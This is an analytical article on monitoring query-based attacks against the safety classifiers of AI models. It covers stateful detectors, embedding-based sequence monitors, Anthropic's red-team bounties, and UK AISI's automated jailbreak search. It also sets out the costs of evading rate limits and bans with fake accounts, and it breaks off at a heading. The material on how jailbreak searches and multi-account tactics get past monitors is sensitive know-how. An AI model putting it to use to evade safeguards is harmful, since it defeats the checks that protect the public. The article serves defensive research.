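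In tests with five attacks on four image classifiers, Blacklight detected every attack. It needed an average of 2 to 7 queries to detect four of them, depending on the attack and classifier, and 19 to 48 to detect the fifth. When Blacklight rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. It flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary pictures. The fingerprints of a million pictures take up about 2 gigabytes. The version that Li, Shan and colleagues published in 2022 detected all eight attacks they tried.

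Li and colleagues also compared Blacklight with the older system, using attackers who continued after a detection. The older system flagged less than 2% of the attack queries, and between 78% and 100% of the attacks succeeded. Blacklight stopped all the attacks. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the older system is designed to close the account after each detection, so it clears its memory at that point, but the test didn't close accounts.

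### More detection, more false positives

Lowering Blacklight's threshold from 25 matching codes to 15 lets it recognise queries that are less alike. Li and colleagues tested this against attackers who could change a picture four times as much as in the main tests. The detection rate for one attack rose from 40% to 95%, but for HopSkipJump it stayed at 40%. The false positive rate rose from about zero to 0.74%, or 7,400 for every million ordinary pictures.

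Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved limits on how well such systems can do. In their simplest model, the system rounds each feature of a picture to the nearest whole number and flags a query if the result is the same as for an earlier one. The attacker adds random noise with a standard deviation of $\beta$. For a picture with just one feature, the detection rate $\alpha^{\text{det}}$ and the false positive rate $\alpha^{\text{fp}}$ satisfy

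$$\alpha^{\text{det}} \le 1 - \left(2 - 2\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)\right)(1-\alpha^{\text{fp}})$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the first bracket is the chance that the noise moves the feature by more than half a unit. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and there are almost no false positives, the system can detect at most 68% of attack queries. If $\beta$ is 1, the limit falls to 38%, and accepting 10% false positives raises it only to 44%.

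Experiments with Blacklight's fingerprints and another kind, on collections of up to a million pictures, fitted this pattern. Detecting more attack queries always meant more false positives, and the trade-off got worse when the attack queries were further apart. But spreading out the queries also hurts the attacker, because they then give a less accurate idea of which change to make next.

Blacklight did so well in the main tests because the attacks sent very similar queries. In the examples Li and colleagues measured, consecutive attack queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than randomly chosen ordinary pictures. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) later reported adaptive attacks that defeated such systems.

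Researchers have since looked for evidence beyond a single close match. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) points out that two harmless queries can be unexpectedly similar, so comparing queries one pair at a time can produce false positives. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) also looks for patterns over time in the classifier's answers, which may reveal a search even when the queries look different.

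### Why meaning is harder to compare than pixels

Someone attacking an image classifier needs a final picture that looks almost the same as the original, so many of the queries along the way are bound to resemble each other. Someone attacking a text classifier can vary the queries much more. "How do I get into a locked car?" and "My keys are on the driver's seat and the doors won't open" ask for much the same help but share hardly any words, so fingerprints based on exact wording would miss the connection. Such fingerprints would also match "Which mushrooms are safe to eat?" with "Which mushrooms are unsafe to eat?", which differ by two letters but ask for opposite lists.

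Monitors for language models therefore usually compare embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar content tend to get similar lists. For two lists $u$ and $v$, the usual measure is cosine similarity:

$$\text{similarity}(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two requests, computed from the lists of numbers that represent their text, equals 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. But texts can be similar in topic, style or format without having the same purpose, so no value proves that two requests belong to the same attack.

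Similar requests are also less suspicious in text than in images. An image classifier rarely gets hundreds of nearly identical pictures from ordinary users, but thousands of students may ask a chatbot about the same homework problem. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* that after a language monitor finds a group of similar requests, it must therefore also judge whether the group is harmful.

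### Tests on language-model traffic

Many tests with language models deal with decomposition attacks, in which someone splits a harmful task into innocent-looking questions and combines the answers. Searching for a gap in a classifier is a different kind of attack, but both can be hard to recognise from a single query.

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested a monitor that tracks individual users. It scores every prompt, keeps each user's 30 most suspicious ones and shows them together to a classifier. The researchers simulated harmful and harmless users with 10 to 400 earlier queries and measured the chance that the monitor would rank a random harmful user as more suspicious than a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Judging the prompts together instead of separately raised this chance from 0.76 to 0.79 with a small classifier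 trained on such attacks, and from 0.71 to 0.86 with a larger general-purpose model. If harmful users also sent many harmless queries, catching them produced far more false positives.

An attacker can avoid a monitor of this kind by using several accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) simulated such attacks in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. They divided hacking tasks among AI agents on different accounts and mixed the agents' requests with 10 or 100 times as much ordinary traffic. Their monitor groups each request with similar earlier ones from all accounts. A language model reviews the related requests only if the new one looks suspicious or the group has accumulated enough weak evidence from different sessions.

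This monitor caught the attacks about 30% earlier than one that judged each conversation separately, and it added almost no delay for about 99% of requests. Its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, which is a concern because a large service may have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. In a two-month red-team exercise, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the attackers reused variations of them on several accounts.

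Even if a company could measure similarity perfectly, it couldn't tell from that alone who is behind the accounts. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) considers groups of accounts that send the same visible queries but may belong to one team that pools the answers or to several unconnected users. For example, ten accounts asking about the same industrial chemical could belong to conspirators or to students in a chemistry class.

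The monitor also has to raise its flag at the right time, and one with an excellent overall score can fail to do so. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. The monitors that judged the agent's actions were good at telling harmful transcripts from harmless ones, scoring 0.95 for decomposition attacks on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. But every monitor did poorly on these attacks when the researchers gave credit only if its first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task.

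After its attack on Anthropic's classifiers, UK AISI recommended monitoring queries in batches. Sabolić and colleagues tested a form of this against automated searches. They adapted the monitor that groups requests across accounts and attacked it with two methods, UK AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking and the older PAIR. The attacker saw only whether each query passed. For each of 35 harmful requests, Boundary Point Jailbreaking could use up to 250,000 queries and PAIR up to 9,600.

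Once five similar queries accumulate, a language model checks whether they look like an attack. If so, the monitor blocks the group and every later query that falls into it, no matter who sends it. The attacker then sees only blocks, so the search stalls.

Against a classifier that judged each query separately, UK AISI's method succeeded on 77% of the harmful requests and PAIR on 80%. With the group check, these figures fell to 0% and 9%. The attack runs contained no harmless traffic, so it is uncertain how well the monitor would find the same searches among millions of other conversations. The researchers also counted a success whenever a harmful request passed the classifier, without checking whether a model would answer it usefully. When they adapted the attacks to the monitor, the success rate rose to as high as 100%.

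In a separate test with real chatbot prompts, the group check also raised the share of harmless queries blocked from 0.35% to 3.5%. On a service with 10 million harmless queries a day, that would mean 350,000 false positives instead of 35,000. By comparison, Anthropic's newer system flagged 0.05% of a month's traffic. Sabolić and colleagues suggest that better instructions for the language model might reduce the false positives, but they left this for later work.

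An operator can tolerate more false positives if a group flag leads to a closer look instead of an automatic block. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) takes this approach with people who try to copy a language model by collecting its answers. The detector compares the embeddings of a batch of queries with those of normal traffic, and flags the batch if the difference exceeds a threshold based on past harmless queries. The researchers measure false positives on harmless queries that they didn't use to set the threshold. The flag doesn't identify which queries are suspicious, so someone has to investigate the batch before taking action against a particular user.

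## Red-team tests of the classifiers that guard language models

In most of the laboratory experiments, computer programs attacked classifiers that no business depended on. AI companies also pay groups of people, called red teams, to attack the classifiers that protect their products. They often recruit them through bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the weaknesses they report. Anthropic has published detailed results from red-team tests of several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers.

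### Training a classifier from written rules

Anthropic generates its own training examples, so it doesn't have to wait for labelled examples of real attacks, as developers of spam filters did. It starts from a constitution, a list of rules about what the classifier should allow and block. The rules allow recipes for mustard, for instance, but not for mustard gas. Claude then writes many examples of allowed and forbidden requests and answers, and Anthropic varies them by translating them and imitating the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic trains the classifiers on these examples, along with harmless requests from a contractor that help to limit false positives. If a new kind of attack appears, the company can change the rules and generate new examples. In the experiments in *Constitutional Classifiers*, larger classifiers were more robust, and adding more kinds of variation to the training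 examples generally improved robustness too.

Anthropic first tested a prototype over two months, during which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to make a guarded Claude model answer ten forbidden questions, for a prize of up to $15,000. To succeed, they had to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that got detailed answers to all ten questions, and nobody did. But the prototype blocked too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be practical.

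The company then built a version of the classifiers that needed less compute and tested it on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts. When Claude's own refusals were the only protection, 86% of the attempts succeeded. With the classifiers added, 4.4% did. The classifiers increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

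Participants in the public test of February 2025 spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. Four got through every question, but Anthropic counted only one universal jailbreak. It considered another borderline because the participant had to supply parts of the last answer and make large changes for some other questions. The other two didn't meet the contest's definition. The number of successes is therefore one, two or four, depending on how much a jailbreak may change between questions.

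### Four versions compared

Cunningham and colleagues describe three successive replacements for the system that judged requests and answers separately. The first was a single exchange classifier, which needed 50% more computing. They then added a smaller model that screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the exchange classifier. In the final version, the linear probe did the screening, using almost no computing.

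The probe also contributes to the final decision, which weights its score at 0.55 and the stronger classifier's at 0.45. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores were less correlated with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other, so a probe and a classifier are more likely than two classifiers to catch attempts the other misses.

Red-teamers tried to get all four versions to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, for bounties of up to $35,000. A language model graded each answer against a list of details from an unguarded model's answer. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeds on more than five of the eight questions.

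| Version | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries per vulnerability | Attacks that worked on all eight questions | Added computing cost (original = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small model, then exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
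| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final version saves a lot of computing. Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run the model. Anthropic also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, but that comparison uses the original's 0.38% rate from the small sample. On the measure in the table, the rate fell by about a third, and both intermediate versions refused less.

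The gain in robustness is less certain because it depends on few successes. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. If the first and last versions were equally hard to break, and the 14 vulnerabilities fell at random among their 893,000 queries, the last version would still have one or none about 15% of the time. Anthropic had also replaced half of the questions and changed the prizes by then, but it gave the later red-teamers practice questions and grading lists, which probably made them more effective.

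The zeros in the table cover only the bounty programme. Experts outside it found universal jailbreaks for the third version, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. Cunningham and colleagues also found that a bug in the surrounding software can work as a jailbreak even if the classifier makes no mistake.

### Why fixed tests flatter a defence

The 4.4% success rate came from a collection of attacks that didn't change in response to what the classifiers blocked. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examines how misleading such tests can be, using attacks tuned to each of 12 published defences for language models. Most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. One defence let through 2% of the attacks in a standard collection but 96% of the tuned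 ones.

Fixed tests give such different results partly because developers often train a defence on known attacks and then test it on similar ones. Public collections of attacks are also small, and their attacks predate the defence. A real attacker can try something that appears in neither the training data nor the test.

Four of the 12 defences were separate classifiers that look for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in an email or web page for an AI system to read. An automated search got past three of them more than 90% of the time and got past the fourth one 71% of the time. The search had access to each classifier's confidence score as well as its decision, which is much more information than an attacker gets from a service that reveals only whether it blocked a query.

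More than 500 people also took part in a competition to attack some of the defences. On a selection of tasks, at least one participant succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. Participants usually had less feedback than the automated search, but there were hundreds of them.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how many resources an attack would need. They still consider classifiers useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

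### Learning from the replies

Repeated attempts give an attacker both more feedback and more chances to succeed by luck. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) describes an experiment that separates the two. Language models were given 21 tasks, such as assessing a supplier or reviewing computer code, each with a rule against doing something, such as revealing a password. Another language model had up to 15 attempts to make the defending model break the rule. The attacking model saw every reply and whether the attempt had worked, while the defending model had no memory of earlier attempts. The defending models had no separate classifier, so the experiment measures how much feedback helps an attacker rather than how strong any classifier is.

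The table gives the share of 315 contests that the attacker had won after a given number of attempts.

| Attempts | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A test that stopped after one attempt would have made all three models look almost unbeatable, because only 3 of the 945 first attempts succeeded. Luck alone probably doesn't explain why attackers did better with more attempts. With 15 independent attempts at the first-attempt success rate, they would have won just under 5% of contests, but they won 11.4%.

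A smaller experiment on three of the tasks gives more direct evidence. Attackers had 15 attempts per contest. Those that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while those that couldn't won none of 36. With so few contests, the true success rate without feedback could be as high as about 10%, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. The attackers with feedback saw whole replies, so the advantage may be smaller when attackers learn only that a query was blocked.

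Memory helped the defending models too. In another set of contests, the attacker won 31 of 54 against models that started fresh each time and 17 of 54 against models that remembered the earlier attempts. Sequence monitoring is meant to give a classifier's operator the same kind of advantage.

Jain and colleagues also replayed successful series of attacks. These worked again on the same model in 67% of trials, but on a different model in only 12%. Transfer between models varied widely. Attacks developed on GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while attacks developed on Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114. An attacker who practises on a substitute may therefore do very well or very badly, depending on the substitute.

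### An automated search with only yes-or-no feedback

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated attack from the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for two of the best-defended systems on the market. The attack's only feedback was whether the system had blocked each query. In November 2025 the researchers ran it against the classifiers that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the input classifier that guarded GPT-5. Anthropic confirmed that it knew of no earlier fully automated attack that had succeeded without inside information, and OpenAI confirmed that it knew of none that had succeeded against its system without starting from jailbreaks written by people.

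The institute then tested the jailbreaks on biological misuse questions that the search hadn't used. The score was the share of specific technical details on a checklist that the answer included. Without the attack, both systems scored 0%.

| | Anthropic's classifiers | GPT-5's input classifier |
|---|---:|---:|
| Queries used in the search | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost of the queries | $330 | $210 |
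| Average score | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best score in 50 tries per question | 39.9% | 94.3% |
| Average score with simple extra prompting | 68% | not reported |
| Best score with simple extra prompting | 80.4% | not reported |

These averages leave out queries that got no answer. The best-of-50 scores apply only if the attacker can tell which answer is best, which may be difficult without the checklist. The two systems were tested on different questions, so the scores don't show which company's classifier was weaker.

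The attack has other limits. The search triggered a great many flags, which would have mattered if the accounts hadn't been exempt from bans. The search targeted only the classifiers. To get past the models' own refusals, which is much easier, the researchers added a simple jailbreak that a person had found. They also didn't test classifiers whose decisions are highly random.

The method took months to develop. According to UK AISI, a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. The institute withheld some details from the public paper and found that experienced engineers working from it still had a lot of research to do. It told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publication, and both have since developed defenses against it. Anthropic had designed its classifiers mainly to stop less skilled attackers with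 smaller budgets.

The $330 therefore covers only a small part of the cost. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's staff, other than senior leaders, earn up to about $195,000 a year. Three months of a researcher's time would cost up to $49,000, or almost 150 times as much as the queries. But the attacker pays for the development only once. Anyone who gets the finished program could run it again for a few hundred dollars, as long as their accounts stay open.

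The system that the institute defeated was probably not Anthropic's probe-based version, which the company began trying on real traffic on 1 December 2025, four days after the date of the attacked system. Anthropic's own researchers later ran the attack again. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past the latest deployed classifier, depending on which Claude model answered. The researchers judged each exchange separately, so the test couldn't show whether Anthropic would have noticed the search itself.

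Zhu and colleagues mainly wanted to know how much a jailbreak reduces the quality of the model's answers. A complicated jailbreak can confuse the model as well as the classifier, which gives the defender some extra protection. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, two attacks on the older classifiers cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science exam from 74% to 49% with one attack and 32% with the other.

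This protection is shrinking as models improve. Across 28 jailbreaks and five science tests, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score. Claude Opus 4.6, with the most time to reason, lost 7.7%, and the institute's attack lowered its score by only about 2%. Versions of the attack that were better at evading the classifier did no more damage to the answers. In Lowd and Meek's terms, the minimal cost of evading this classifier is close to zero, so the defender has to rely on the attack being hard to find.

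Zhu and colleagues advise companies not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable when they argue that it is safe to release. However, all five tests were multiple-choice. In a preliminary experiment with a longer task, some of the jailbreaks lowered Opus 4.6's performance by an average of 40%.

### How long experts need

The AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the earlier model to answer questions about biological misuse and more than seven hours for the later one, a 40-fold increase.

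The two times measure different kinds of work, however. The expert broke the earlier model with an attack that was already public, but had to invent a new one for the later model. If someone published the new attack, the next person might also need only minutes to break the later model, until the company blocked the attack. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, calls working time a "pretty rough metric".

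The improvement is also uneven. One model resisted for about five hours on questions about biological misuse, but only 10 minutes on questions about another kind of harm. Two recent models from different companies took 30 minutes and five hours to break in the same category. Davies attributes the progress to targeted spending on safeguards, including separate classifiers, rather than to smarter models. This fits the results of a public competition, in which the models' general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. The institute has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested.

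In 2026 the institute tested how well OpenAI's models resisted requests for help with hacking. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. According to the security company Penligent's account of OpenAI's safety documentation, the institute also found universal jailbreaks for the next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones.

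The research organisation FAR.AI had less success with a model from the same generation. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four models reliably. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300. It never found one for the first two models, so the $14,000 isn't the price of a jailbreak. A better attacker might need less, and others might spend far more and still fail. OpenAI's fixes may partly explain why FAR.AI had less success than the institute, whose team may also have been more skilled or had better tools.

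### From expert testers to ordinary attackers

When a red team finds a jailbreak in seven hours, it shows that someone with the same skills and access could find it in about that time. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer. But a novice can also copy a published jailbreak, and the time experts need to invent one doesn't show how quickly it will spread. The institute also cautions that it measured whether a model complied, not whether the information was accurate or a novice could use it.

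A red-team test that finds no way past a classifier is harder to interpret than one that does. If the February 2025 test had ended two days early, Anthropic could have reported that nobody had got through all the questions. Four people eventually did, and a company with millions of users can't assume that none is as skilled or as patient as those four.

Participants in that test also had advantages that a criminal would lack. Besides the automatic grader, they had classifiers that did not change during the test. Anthropic says that in normal operation it could investigate people who repeatedly set off the classifiers and update the classifiers in response. The institute's accounts could also keep sending queries no matter how often they were flagged. On an ordinary account, the flags would probably have ended the search long before 660,000 queries, unless the attacker had more accounts.

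## Rate limits, account bans and the price of a new account

A company can set a rate limit, which caps the number of queries an account may send in a given time, whether or not the classifier flags them. It can also cap only flagged queries, which leaves most customers alone but makes an account with too many flags wait before it can send more. It can also close an account permanently after a certain number of flags.

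Suppose an attacker has to send 660,000 queries, as UK AISI did in its search against Anthropic's classifiers, and the classifier flags half of them. With a rate limit of 1,000 queries a day per account, the search would take one account almost two years, but 100 accounts could finish it in a week. If the limit were instead ten flagged queries a day per account, one account would need 90 years and 1,000 accounts would need 33 days. The attacker could use the same 1,000 accounts for the next search. If the company closed every account at its tenth flag, the search would use up 33,000 accounts.

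These limits do little to stop someone who can easily open more accounts. OpenAI lets developers who build on its models label each of their users, so that it can block one user instead of the whole product. It warns that these blocks work only if developers "prevent blocked users from opening a new account".

### The cost of a search in accounts

If a search takes $Q$ queries, the classifier flags a share $f$ of them and accounts close after $k$ flags, the number of accounts the attacker needs is

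$$N = \frac{Qf}{k}$$

The table uses 660,000 queries and assumes that the classifier flags half of them. That share is a guess based on the image attacks that Debenedetti and colleagues tested. The last column assumes that the company recognises 90% of the attacker's new accounts and closes them before they become useful.

| Account closes after | Accounts needed | Cost at 10 cents each | Cost at $1 each | Cost at $1 each if the company recognises 90% |
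|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 flag | 330,000 | $33,000 | $330,000 | $3,300,000 |
| 3 flags | 110,000 | $11,000 | $110,000 | $1,100,000 |
| 10 flags | 33,000 | $3,300 | $33,000 | $330,000 |
| 100 flags | 3,300 | $330 | $3,300 | $33,000 |

If an account costs 10 cents and is banned after ten flags, each flag costs the attacker one cent, the price of 20 queries. The accounts would then cost ten times the $330 that UK AISI spent on queries. This gives the attacker some reason to avoid flags, but not enough to send hundreds of thousands of extra queries to avoid a few hundred flags, as some of the modified image attacks did.

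False positives limit how low the threshold for a ban can go. At the 0.05% flag rate of Anthropic's newer system, someone who sends 50 harmless queries a day would get a flag about every 40 days, so an AI company that closed accounts at the first flag would soon lose many regular customers. The tenth flag would take more than a year. But a business with 1,000 such users on one account would reach it within half a day, and a toxicologist would reach it much sooner than a novelist. AI companies therefore need to discard old flags after a while or adjust the threshold to the customer, and an attacker can exploit either policy.

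A delay in closing accounts can matter more than the number of flags that triggers the closure. Suppose each account sends 1,000 queries a day, the classifier flags half of them, and the company closes the account one day after its tenth flag. By then the account has collected about 510 flags. The attacker needs only about 650 accounts for the whole search, which cost $65 at 10 cents each. With a seven-day delay, the attacker needs fewer than 100. OpenAI usually waits seven days before cutting off an organisation, although it can block individual users sooner if it is confident that they broke the rules.

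Account linking, or working out that several accounts belong to the same person or group, has the opposite effect. The company can look for shared payment cards, phone numbers or internet addresses, or for accounts that are always active at the same times. Recognising half of the attacker's new accounts doubles the cost, and recognising 99% multiplies it by 100. Linking also helps the company connect an attacker's queries. If the company blocks everything that resembles an earlier attack, as Sabolić and colleagues' monitor does, those blocks still apply when the attacker opens a new account.

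### What fake accounts cost

Many online services check new users by texting a code to their phone. Some businesses keep thousands of SIM cards and receive these codes for a fee, so that customers can open fake accounts in bulk. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, launched in December 2025, tracks the prices for more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives averages for the year to July 2025:

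| Country or platform | Average price per verification | Cost of 33,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Russia | $0.08 | $2,640 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $3,300 |
| United States | $0.26 | $8,580 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $106,920 |
| Japan | $4.93 | $162,690 |
| Facebook's owner Meta, worldwide | $0.08 | $2,640 |
| X and Instagram, worldwide | $0.10 | $3,300 |
| Amazon, worldwide | $0.12 | $3,960 |
| Telegram, worldwide | $0.89 | $29,370 |
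| WhatsApp, worldwide | $1.02 | $33,660 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID. The Jerusalem Post reports that prices also vary by platform, with an American number costing about $3 for use on WhatsApp but 8 cents for use on X. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the research, said stricter vetting by the platforms might explain why messaging apps are more expensive.

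The cheapest verifications often don't work. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If the buyer also pays for failures, a 10-cent verification that works 21% of the time costs an average of 48 cents per success. The difference between the sellers was largely due to virtual phone numbers, which many platforms now recognise and block. Numbers from physical SIM cards are much harder to distinguish from those of ordinary customers.

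Anthropic rejects internet phone numbers and allows at most three Claude accounts per number, according to its help page *Verify your phone number*. An attacker who wanted 33,000 accounts would need 11,000 real numbers. A seller can manage that more easily than one person can, because the seller can use the same SIM card on hundreds of other platforms. The prices in the table also cover only the text message. Sending queries automatically usually requires a paid account, and thousands of accounts that share a few payment cards are easy to link. An account that can run a search on a leading AI model is therefore likely to cost more than the cheapest accounts in the table.

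With Twitter's permission, Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013), in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, bought 121,027 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months. The median price was 4 cents, and sellers delivered 70% of orders within a day. Accounts with a confirmed email address cost 56% more than those without one, but still less than 5 cents. Phone verification raised prices much more. Sellers asked 45 cents to $1.50 for a phone-verified Facebook account and 10 cents for one without. The researchers had no permission to buy Facebook accounts, so they could not check that these were real.

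When Twitter required a CAPTCHA, 92% of the sellers' sign-up attempts failed, but the sellers kept trying. They also used thousands of hijacked computers, so most of the accounts came from different internet addresses, and they typically held accounts for a month before selling them. Twitter's usual detection methods looked for spamming, so they caught only 8% of the accounts that the researchers bought and left unused.

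Thomas and colleagues then built a classifier that recognised each seller's accounts by how the seller named and registered them. Twitter used it to shut down an estimated 95% of the sellers' accounts, including those not yet sold. Of the accounts that the researchers bought immediately afterwards, 90% had already been shut down. Two weeks later the figure was 54%. In the worked example, this would have raised the number of accounts needed from 33,000 to 330,000, but only to about 72,000 after two weeks. The sellers may have borne some of that cost, since many offered to replace dead accounts within 48 hours, and prices didn't rise noticeably. A single purge therefore protects only briefly unless the company also recognises the fake accounts that sellers register afterwards.

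### Copying Claude through 24,000 accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the more than 16 million exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

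Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers with large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests to make it harder to detect. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. The 33,000 accounts in the worked example are therefore not absurd, especially since an attacker could rent access to an existing network instead of building one. OffSeq's *How fake signups drive AI fraud*, a summary of threat reports, describes resellers who use fake accounts to offer AI access at 70% to 90% below the normal price. But a reseller might not want a customer who gets thousands of accounts banned, or might charge them much more.

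The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, compared with 20 in the worked example. An account full of flagged weapons questions might not last as long, because most requests used for copying look harmless. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst. Anthropic says the pattern became clear when variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

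Anthropic doesn't say when the campaigns started or when it noticed them, so it is hard to say how long detection took. It caught MiniMax while the copying was still going on and says this gave it an unprecedented view of such an attack, which suggests that it usually finds out later. MiniMax's total is about 20 times the number of queries in UK AISI's search, but some of it may have come after Anthropic noticed. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The case does show that coordinated accounts can send millions of queries to a company that is looking for them. DeepSeek's campaign was less than a quarter the size of UK AISI's search, but Anthropic still identified it. The accounts had shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at the same times.

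Anthropic has since added tools to detect coordinated accounts and shares technical evidence with other AI companies and cloud providers. It has also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes that people most often used to set up fraudulent accounts.

### Identity checks and vetted access

A banned user can replace a phone number much more easily than a face. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company asks some users for a physical government photo ID, and sometimes a live selfie, for certain capabilities and as part of its safety checks. Many accounts may therefore never have to verify. If they did, an attacker with 33,000 accounts would need a large supply of stolen documents or many accomplices.

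Under its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google may restrict a repeat violator's whole Google account, not just access to its AI products. This may deter someone who keeps ten years of email there, but not someone with a fake account. Google also keeps prompts and answers from its Gemini developer interface for 55 days to look for violations, according to its *Abuse monitoring* page. Some of the evidence might therefore be gone before an attacker finishes a search spread over several months.

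All three companies also offer vetted access, which relaxes some safeguards or provides specialised models for people whose legitimate work requires them. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels. Individuals and organisations can apply for Defense Access, which covers work such as analysing malware. Red Team Access is for organisations that are paid to break into systems with the owner's permission. Each organisation may have up to 75 approved users, and must provide evidence of its work and confirm that it runs background checks. Specialized Access covers tests of systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews applications for this level with the US government. By default, Anthropic keeps members' data to look for misuse.

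OpenAI calls its programme for security work Daybreak. Individuals can apply for the lower level, Daybreak Blue, if they have a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key. The higher level, Daybreak Red, is open only to approved organisations, with rare exceptions. Daybreak Blue doesn't relax the safeguards on OpenAI's newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* does background checks on organisations and gives access only to their internal security teams. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* reports more than 650 partners.

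Vetted access lets a company block more requests from ordinary accounts, because specialists have another way to do their work, though it doesn't make ordinary accounts harder to get. It also makes approved accounts worth stealing or renting, since whoever holds one may not need a jailbreak. This is probably why OpenAI requires physical keys and all three companies forbid members to resell access. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that it doesn't expect the extra identification to prevent all misuse.

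### The cost to legitimate users

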